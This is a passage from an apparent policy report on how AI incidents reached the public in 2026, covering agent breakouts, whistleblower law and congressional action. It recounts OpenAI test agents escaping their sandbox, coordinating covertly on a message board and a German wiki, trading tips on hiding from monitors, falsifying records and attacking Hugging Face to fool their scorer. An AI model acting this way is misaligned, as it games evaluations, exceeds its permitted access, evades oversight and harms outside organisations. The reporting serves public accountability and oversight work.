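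On 27 June a security tool alerted staff to unusual activity, which they traced to the hacking test and the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Late on 4 July the agents overloaded the server and it failed. The next day responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it, and they took it offline. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server software, about the flaw. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

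One team at OpenAI knew of the problem in late May. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents were still unaware of the message board in early July. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* is therefore imprecise in concluding that OpenAI knew in late May.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed first, through monitoring that uses AI to sort security alerts, and cut off their access on 13 July. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out three days later, while Hugging Face was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data. By then the company had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know which model had carried it out. It had tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the material, so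 it used an open-weight model on its own computers.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to agents breaking into its own systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. When OpenAI told Hugging Face, it replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had found an OpenAI server's address in its own investigation. The companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack, and OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July. If Hugging Face had not been investigating too, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection.

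OpenAI took nine days to find out, then told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. An independent account appeared another 36 days later.

### What OpenAI published, and when

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test, but it did not mention the warning signs from May and June. Two days later, Greg Brockman told journalists that OpenAI was still investigating, and Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack.

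On 28 July Hugging Face published a technical timeline, which Willison (2026) called "extremely detailed". The same day, OpenAI added that the agents had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services.

The public first heard on 5 August, from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, that agents had been using message boards since May. Fortune (2026) points out that companies usually give such details in a blog post or written report, and that OpenAI gave the talk after the organisers approached it. OpenAI revealed only on 26 August, in a 37-page report, that its own staff had noticed some of this in May.

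The ten-day delay in the table therefore makes the warnings look faster than they were. The attack began on 11 July, but the first clear warning sign came on 26 May. The public heard about the message boards 71 days after that sign. After 92 days, it heard that OpenAI's staff had seen one. An early-warning system would most need to shorten these two delays, because Hugging Face could have used the information before the attack.

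### What METR and Redwood Research added

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's report. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

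The researchers also corrected the motive that OpenAI had given in July, which was that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the test answers. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to all their test tasks. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had got the answers and fail them for cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's first account was prompt but got the motive wrong, which matters because an agent trying to fool its examiners is a different warning sign from one trying to steal the answers. Companies that publish early need to correct their accounts later, and somebody else needs to check them.

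Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents. METR partly filled that gap, reporting that the researchers told agents to use one particular method for each task and warned that other approaches would fail. Some tasks were impossible with the permitted method, which led agents to look for ways to cheat.

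More than 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had deliberately falsified. All the examples METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, and agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But late discovery can damage the evidence. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By then, agents had enough control of its systems that they could probably have edited or deleted messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed anything important but can't rule it out.

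The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned only two days but invited them back when they pointed out gaps in the data. They started with about 285 transcripts and ended with about 1,300, far too many to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, although that model had taken part in the attack. Its analysis sometimes made the agents' conduct look more innocent than it was. The researchers could not query the research model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had made it inaccessible.

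OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR also admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out, so they could not check its claims.

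OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It explained that agents first gained administrator access to the server on 26 June and made their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. Nearly all the data came from the final week. Peter Wildeford compared the inquiry to investigating a plane crash after somebody had destroyed the wreckage.

The researchers did get most of the relevant transcripts, so that comparison is too harsh. But their remit did not cover how OpenAI handled the warning signs, so they could not establish why a team that saw agents on the internet in May had not alerted the right people, and the public has only OpenAI's own explanation.

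### Why the news was late

A company may fail to report an incident for any of four reasons, all of which occurred at OpenAI: it doesn't know about the incident, doesn't see its significance, is still investigating, or has chosen not to tell anyone.

From 11 to 20 July, OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Forlini concluded that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI largely agrees, and says that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. A legal reporting deadline can't do much about delays in detection if it is counted from when the company discovers the incident.

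In May and June OpenAI had the evidence but did not see its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and did not act on them. OpenAI accepts that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of them could have led to an earlier response. It says that misbehaviour by agents doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it may take experts from several teams.

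Some evidence supports that explanation. OpenAI reported the software flaw to JFrog within a day of finding the damage to its server, because security teams have a well-known procedure for flaws in other people's software. Nobody seems to have had a procedure for agents leaving each other notes. The explanation is less convincing for the forbidden internet access, since the sandbox was there to prevent it. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviour staff must report to senior people, and who can stop a test.

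OpenAI was investigating between 21 July and 26 August. The amount of data justified some delay. METR's researchers alone used about $400,000 worth of AI computing in six days. But a company can publish a short notice before it finishes investigating. Hugging Face published one three days after it had stopped the attack, when it didn't yet know who was responsible and was still unsure of the damage, and OpenAI published its own a day after making the connection. OpenAI could also have given the date of the attack sooner, though it may have needed more time to find out what its staff had noticed in May.

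### The German wiki

OpenAI chose to stay silent about the wiki, at least in the last few weeks. According to a timeline by Willison, agents began posting on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers, on 24 May. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. Activity stopped on 22 June, except for a last burst in early July.

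Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the agents used the site to share tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. The agents stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the pages. The researchers who later found the edits took this as a sign that OpenAI had discovered the agents and shut them down. If OpenAI did so on 22 June, somebody there knew for 74 days before Reuters published the story on 4 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) says less precisely that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face.

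An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in that report. The company also compared the incident to others it had already disclosed, and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting this kind of behaviour. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*.

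The first explanation accounts for the wiki's absence from one report, but OpenAI could have published another. The comparison with earlier incidents is partly fair, because the public had known about the message boards since 5 August, but these agents had taken over someone else's website. Representative Pat Ryan also said that OpenAI had refused to answer when he and a colleague asked whether it knew of cases similar to Hugging Face. The lack of a standard had not stopped OpenAI from announcing its part in the Hugging Face attack within a day. The main difference was that Hugging Face had already gone public.

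The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. So outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline in the EU's rules, or whether European officials knew before the press did.

The cause of the delay in the other three incidents can't be determined without knowing when each company found out. In the Medicare case, OpenAI might have discovered the problem on 9 September and told the Australian government the next day, or it might have known since June. The delay would be 84 days either way, but the remedy would be better monitoring in the first case and a stricter duty to report in the second. Any public notice of an incident should therefore give the date of discovery as well as the date of the event.

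### What the sample leaves out

Five incidents are too few for a reliable average, and they are not a random sample because they include only cases that became public. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, emphasises that outside researchers, not a monitoring system, discovered the wiki. They found it by searching the open web. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon found more sites where rogue agents had gathered. Searching the web would not reveal an incident confined to a company's own computers.

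The sample also favours short delays. If agents took over a website on 1 October 2026 and the news took 104 days to come out, as OpenAI's admission about the wiki did, the public would learn of it on 13 January 2027. Slower cases from earlier in the year may also still be hidden, so delays are probably longer overall than the table shows.

Three of the five cases involve OpenAI. It may have had more incidents than its competitors, or researchers and journalists may have examined it more closely after July. The table omits similar episodes at Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation. Complete logs would let an outsider calculate delays for every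 incident, including those that never reached the press.

All five cases are also incidents, in which a model did something that a victim, moderator or researcher could notice. A model may have a dangerous capability without doing anything noticeable. The public waited 42 days for Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had kept the model to itself and nobody had leaked its existence, the public would have had no date from which to measure the delay.

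## What happens when employees speak out or journalists investigate?

Employees can tell outsiders about a model that their company has never announced, and journalists don't need the company's consent to publish what they learn. Both matter most when a company has decided to keep quiet. But US law mainly protects warnings that few people will ever see. A safety researcher fired for writing to California's attorney general can sue, but one fired for telling a newspaper the same thing probably can't.

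### Six ways to pass on a warning

An employee can use more than one of the routes in the table. Many would start inside the company and go further only if nothing happened.

| Route | Legal protection | Main personal cost | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal channel | California's SB 53, mainly for safety staff; EU law for breaches of the AI Act | Managers may guess who made the report | A quick fix if managers agree, but outsiders learn nothing |
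| Regulator | SB 53 for catastrophic risks and breaches of the law; EU law for breaches of the AI Act | Possible retaliation and a long legal case | Officials know, but may lack the power to act |
| Member of Congress | Unclear under SB 53; a pending federal bill would protect it | Possible retaliation, or a dispute over a confidentiality agreement | Questions to the company, perhaps a hearing |
| Journalist | None explicit in SB 53; EU law in limited circumstances | Dismissal or a lawsuit if the company identifies the source | The company may have to confirm the story |
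| Resignation and public statement | The same as for a journalist | Salary and any shares not yet earned | Wide attention, often with little new evidence |
| Joint letter | The same as for a journalist | Smaller for each person if many sign | Shows how many employees share a worry |

SB 53 requires large developers to run an internal channel that safety staff can use anonymously. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any the report accuses. A channel like this might have helped at OpenAI, where one team saw agents on the internet in late May 2026 but the leaders responsible for incidents still hadn't heard of the agents' message board in early July. But with quarterly sharing, a report made in May might not have reached the directors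 until August, after the attack on Hugging Face.

Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a company may still be able to work out who wrote an anonymous report, especially if few people are allowed to use the channel, and that the law doesn't explicitly forbid it to try. Employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but the section that protects them from retaliation requires "reasonable cause", a stricter standard. Someone with an honest hunch could therefore use the channel correctly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under that section.

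A report to the attorney general alerts someone outside the company to the danger, but the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody has broken the law. Members of Congress can ask about anything, legal or not, but SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority", which may not include them. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, argues that AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements also discourage staff from approaching Congress.

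### Why ordinary whistleblower law fits badly

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but much of what alarms AI employees is legal. For example, Anthropic probably broke no law when Mythos Preview posted its escape method online.

The federal statute that protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public covers only government employees. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal protections for private-sector workers generally apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most states protect only reports of legal violations, though New York goes further. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the breakout that reached Hugging Face and told the government, and they conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected that person.

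Whether SB 53 would protect an employee depends on how much harm the employee could foresee. An engineer who saw the agents on the internet in May could have argued that they were evading their developer's control, one of the dangers the law lists. But the engineer would also have needed reasonable cause to expect harm large enough to meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and a few agents leaving each other notes probably would not have seemed enough. The "substantial and specific danger" standard would have been easier to meet because, as Sayidali and colleagues note, courts have not interpreted it to require a catastrophe.

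SB 53 helps employees more by outlawing some conduct that used to be legal. A large developer now breaks the law if it ignores its own safety framework or makes materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to a government agency. If a developer's framework requires a safety test before internal use and a manager skips it, any employee can report that, whether or not they work on safety. But employees of a company with a vague framework will have fewer breaches to report.

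### California, the EU and Congress

| | California SB 53 | EU Whistleblowing Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Covers breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026 | Not law; lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first |
| Who has protection | Safety staff who report catastrophic risks; all employees who report breaches of the law | Employees, contractors, suppliers, shareholders, job applicants and former workers | Current and former employees; accounts differ on contractors |
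| What they can report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the law | Breaches of the AI Act | Security failures, breaches of federal law on AI, and failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |
| Whom they can tell | Managers, the attorney general or a federal authority | The company or public authorities; the public in some cases | Managers, the Justice Department or Congress |
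| Remedies for retaliation | Damages, court orders and legal fees; fines of up to $10,000 | Reinstatement and full back pay | Reinstatement and double back pay |

The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is how few people they may cover. The law defines "covered employees" as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court could read this as most people whose work involves safety, or as a few members of one team. Changes to the bill removed contractors from the protections, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility. Excluding contractors matters because companies often hire them to attack models before release. Outside evaluators are also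 unprotected, so a METR employee working at Anthropic would be worse placed to report a danger than a covered Anthropic employee in the same office.

The law does make retaliation easier to prove. An employee only has to show that their reporting probably contributed to, say, their dismissal. The company must then show by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. The risk of losing such a case should deter a company more than the $10,000 fine, an amount that a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in about every ten and a half minutes.

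The EU protects far more people. Koivula and Koch, in a guide for the Future of Life Institute, explain that it also covers relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation. A whistleblower can go public if they have reported a breach and the company or authorities haven't dealt with it properly within the time limit, usually three months. They can do so at once if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public, or that authorities are colluding with the company. Without the exception for imminent danger, an employee who reported OpenAI's agents on 26 May 2026 and faced the usual three-month wait could not have gone public until 26 August. OpenAI published its own account that day, more than six weeks after the attack began.

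EU countries implement the directive differently, and it is unclear whether it covers risks that arise only from internal deployment. It also doesn't protect most employees in San Francisco, because it covers only working relationships that fall under EU law.

Employees can report concerns to the EU's AI Office through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It lets people professionally connected to a developer submit documents anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and decides within fourteen whether it can handle the case (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, it should tell the sender what it has done. An American employee who used the tool would be relying mainly on anonymity for protection.

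Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, had also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, but a Senate vote to begin debate on that bill failed in July, 50 to 46, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

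The federal bill would offer no rewards, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission can pay people who report securities fraud. Koivula and Koch credit the commission's programme with recovering more than $6.3 billion in sanctions since 2010. Double back pay might be generous to an employee who lives on a salary, but its value to someone at an AI company would depend largely on whether a court counted lost shares as pay.

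### What employees have revealed

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company for life. His refusal put at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The disclosure was valuable because it concerned contract terms, so nobody had to share Kokotajlo's views about AI to see the problem. It also gave outsiders a reason not to take former employees' silence as reassurance.

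That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't cover risks that were still legal. Their complaint about the agreements was first-hand evidence, while their views on how dangerous AI would become were informed opinion.

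The reason for an employee's departure is sometimes disputed. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell from this whether OpenAI retaliated, and colleagues who can't tell either may keep their own objections to themselves. SB 53 wouldn't protect most employees who raise child-safety concerns, unless they also report a breach of the law, because the harm is rarely catastrophic as the law defines it.

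On 8 September 2026, 27-year-old Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports more than 125 million views, which is probably the safer figure because one person can view a post several times.

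Coxon's main new evidence was about what people inside the companies say to each other. He said that executives and senior researchers expressed fears in private that they toned down for the press, and he told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". He disclosed no secret test result or unreported incident in these posts. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, and that he feared what the pressure to race would do later. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he told CNN current models posed no risk of extinction.

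Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed part of this the same week. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes him as saying that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and reports that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. This is stronger evidence than Coxon's account alone, because Hubinger still worked there and spoke under his own name. But his estimate runs to about 2036, while Coxon's warning was about 2030. Their beliefs don't establish how likely the disaster is, but they do show that some of the people building these models think the risk is serious and still stay in their jobs.

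In 2026 more than 1,100 employees also signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", about 85 times as many as signed the 2024 letter. A company would find it harder to dismiss that many employees as exceptions than one worried researcher. The number of signatures is evidence of opinion among staff, but not of what any one of them has seen, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how many colleagues read the letter and declined to sign.

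### How journalists find and check a story

Some stories begin with a company's mistake, such as the data leak that exposed Mythos Preview. Others begin with public traces, like the edits that OpenAI's agents left on the German wiki. Many of the rest depend on anonymous sources, including Reuters' reporting on the companies' negotiations with evaluators.

A reporter with a leaked document tries to confirm that it is genuine, perhaps by comparing it with known facts or finding a second person who has seen it. If the source is unnamed, the reporter also has to ask how the source knows and what they might gain. Koivula and Koch advise whistleblowers to write a dated timeline and to stick to facts rather than interpretations. This is also good advice for anyone talking to the press, because a reporter can check dates much more easily than fears.

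The reporter then asks the company for comment, and the answer may be the most valuable part of the story because it can confirm something the company has not yet told the public. Anyone could read the agents' edits on the wiki, but the link to OpenAI was an inference until the company acknowledged the incident, a day after Reuters published. Anthropic acknowledged Mythos Preview when the leak became public. Google disclosed the Gemini incident only after a press report.

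Journalists can also add to what a company has already disclosed. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, recount that after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Reuters reported that the agent had also compromised a client of the technology company Modal.

A leak can establish that a model exists or that somebody wrote a particular message on a particular day, but usually not what the company did next or whether the message was typical. A leaked Slack message about "crunch time" would prove that an employee used the phrase, not that the employee was right. The source also chooses what to leak, and may leave out a reply that explained why there was no problem. A company's denial needs equally careful reading. When Anthropic said that Reuters' account of the negotiations didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, it left open the possibility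 that the account accurately described some of them.

Journalists also make mistakes. Fortune's headline referred to what Coxon "saw in 3 years of working at the lab", and NDTV wrote that he had left Anthropic "after a three-year stint". He had been at Anthropic for four months, and the three years included his time at OpenAI, as the Associated Press article under Fortune's headline makes clear. A legislator who read only the headline would have thought Coxon knew Anthropic much better than he did.

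### Can outsiders trust an insider?

An employee sees only part of a company. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, so he was well placed to judge how quickly models were improving. He also told the *Wall Street Journal* that things "could be out of control" by the end of 2027. Nobody can know that directly from their work, so his account of what he saw and heard deserves more weight than his forecast.

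The delays at OpenAI showed that senior executives don't see everything either. Employees who aren't sure what they have seen can also get a second opinion. Koivula and Koch describe Third Opinion, a service run by Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative, which lets employees ask experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. Another service, Psst, can store an employee's encrypted account of their concerns and contact them only if others raise similar ones.

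Money could distort what insiders say. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested, but NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* reports that he still held stock in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. In his posts, he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and said that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to help OpenAI by damaging Anthropic. Shares give most employees a reason to stay silent. A grudge is a better reason than shares to be suspicious of an insider, though a document from someone with a grudge can still be genuine.

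The people who speak out are also not a random sample of staff. If 10% of a company's staff are deeply alarmed, and each of them is 20 times as likely as a calmer colleague to speak publicly, about 69% of those who speak will be deeply alarmed. An outside body could correct for this by surveying all the technical staff anonymously, which would also reach employees who are alarmed but can't afford to resign.

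Companies also have legitimate secrets, and an employee who reveals a training method or an unfixed software flaw could help rivals or criminals. EU law allows a whistleblower to disclose a trade secret only if doing so is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest. SB 53 limits this risk by protecting reports to officials and managers rather than to the public. That is reasonable if the officials can act, but California's officials often can't unless the company has broken the law. Companies that want fewer leaks therefore have a reason to support stronger regulators, because an employee who expects the attorney general to act has less need to call a reporter.

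## What have legislators and the public done with the warnings?

By 1 December 2026, Congress had passed no law on the dangers of frontier AI. Members of both parties had written letters, held a hearing, introduced bills and founded a caucus, mostly after the attack on Hugging Face. Voters also said AI mattered to them, but the polls can't show whether they were thinking of rogue models or their electricity bills.

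### How legislators hear about AI risk

Legislators learn about AI risk mainly from their staff, from campaigners and companies that ask for meetings, from witnesses at hearings and from replies to their letters. Officials can also brief them in secret.

A private briefing is the easiest of these to arrange and the most one-sided, since nobody else is there to disagree. A letter puts a question on the record, but the company can ignore it unless the sender can issue a subpoena. A hearing can put a chief executive under oath in public. In a classified session, officials can discuss particular weaknesses or foreign programmes, but the legislators who attend can't tell voters what they heard.

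Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on 14 September, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. He wanted it to cover tests of frontier models, China's access to advanced chips and AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. CAISI's public reports were paused, so a classified briefing may have been the quickest way for most senators to learn what the government's testers had found.

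Expert staff are harder to arrange. AI affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, and The Straits Times points out that this divides responsibility among committees that rarely act together. A staff member who knows how to test a model may work for a committee with no say over the relevant bill.

### A campaign that counted its meetings

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, began meeting UK parliamentarians in September 2024. Its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports 140 first briefings, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with only their staff. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

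ControlAI asked parliamentarians to sign a public statement that treats superintelligence as a national security threat. By early May 2026, 125 had signed, 93 of them at Westminster. Those 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7%, had signed.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that about 48.5% of politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed its warning about extinction after a meeting. The figure leaves out anyone who signed by email or before the meeting began. This is an impressive result for a UK team of about three people who started with no contacts in Parliament, and it shows that many legislators will listen to such a warning and sign it if asked.

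The 48.5% rate doesn't show how many politicians the briefings persuaded. Politicians chose whether to accept a meeting, and those who were already worried were probably more likely to accept. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by May. If each was with one politician, that rate would account for at most about 80 of the 125 signatures, so several dozen politicians seem to have signed without needing a meeting. Some of those who signed after a meeting might also have signed without one. ControlAI could separate the effect of the briefings from self-selection by first inviting a random half of a list of legislators, then comparing the two halves before inviting the rest.

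A signature is also weak evidence of how a politician would vote. ControlAI says it wanted the statement to raise awareness and build a coalition, and focused on arguing for a prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the issue. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records a House of Lords debate on 29 January in which a speaker said that more than 100 parliamentarians backed the campaign, and listed a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence among the campaign's proposals. Signing the statement doesn't establish that a parliamentarian wanted a ban, though a listener could easily have concluded that all of them did.

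Far fewer MPs have supported a specific new power than signed the statement. ControlAI advised on a 2026 amendment that would let the government order UK data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. A little over ten MPs backed it, about a quarter of the number who signed, though ControlAI may not have asked all the signatories.

ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* claims that its work sparked two debates in the House of Lords and led to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. The first claim is plausible, since speakers in the January debate named the campaign, but the organisation is judging its own influence. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) says that by March 2026 the organisation had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices. In July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*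 (Ahmed, 2026) reported that politicians in London increasingly thought it should. This is all good evidence that the warnings have received attention, but none of it is legislation.

### Congress asks questions

Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers incidents outside structured testing and systems that a company offers to others. The attack began inside a test and mostly involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

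On 10 August, House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent OpenAI and Anthropic letters containing 23 questions, with a deadline of 24 August. Twenty-nine members signed the letter to OpenAI. One question was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). Five days before the letters, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had been leaving each other messages since May, so disclosure may already have been improving Congress's questions.

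A third letter asked the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, for public hearings with the chief executives under oath. Only Johnson and his Republican committee chairs could arrange this, because members of the minority party can't call a hearing or issue a subpoena. The companies therefore had no legal duty to answer the 23 questions.

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September brought a second wave of letters, including two on 15 September. In one, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to set up a federal programme for assessing AI systems, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The other came from seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026)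 says they asked the leaders of both parties for an "urgent Congressional response" and pointed to dozens of bipartisan bills that committees had already approved.

FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that the ten members criticised OpenAI for taking roughly a week to learn of the attack, and argued that Congress couldn't rely on "self-selected public reporting" by the companies. Some House Democrats also wanted Johnson to delay the recess until the House had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson instead cancelled the votes planned for 17 September, and members left a day early to campaign for the midterm elections.

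### What METR told the Senate

Hawley held a subcommittee hearing on rogue AI on 30 September. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that agents could now complete tasks that would take human experts days. He warned that they worked too fast and did too much for people to supervise them in detail, so companies were relying on AI systems to watch other AI systems. He asked companies and the government to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well the safeguards work and what has gone wrong.

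Several senators agreed with him about incident reports. Blumenthal dismissed the White House accord signed the day before, which Trump had called "morally binding", because a company could stop being morally bound. According to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. The senators could not question Painter about METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, because METR published it 36 days after the hearing.

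Hawley wanted to make companies pay for the damage their agents cause. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he opposed letting companies help write the rules or exempting them from antitrust law, and complained that they talked about the end of the world while avoiding responsibility. Their warnings had evidently got his attention but hadn't made him trust them. He also said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, but he could support strict rules anyway, because an agent that shuts down a hospital does harm whether or not superintelligence is possible.

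### Two blocked bills

Senators tried twice in September to pass AI safety bills by unanimous consent, and a single objection blocked each one. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems, but Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. On 29 September Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board with the power to enforce standards. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

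So neither bill got a vote. The record shows one senator against each, but not how many would have been in favour. Warner said he had not spoken to any senator in either party who thought Congress didn't need to act, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). But Kennedy told Fox News Digital that his own party had "no appetite" for doing anything. Both can be true if senators favour action in general but not any bill they have seen.

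Cruz was negotiating a different safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. On the morning of Warner's attempt, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that those talks had stalled and that no committee would act before the election. Warner promised to keep pushing but expected Congress to be away until after 3 November, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

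### Forty-eight hours, and a caucus

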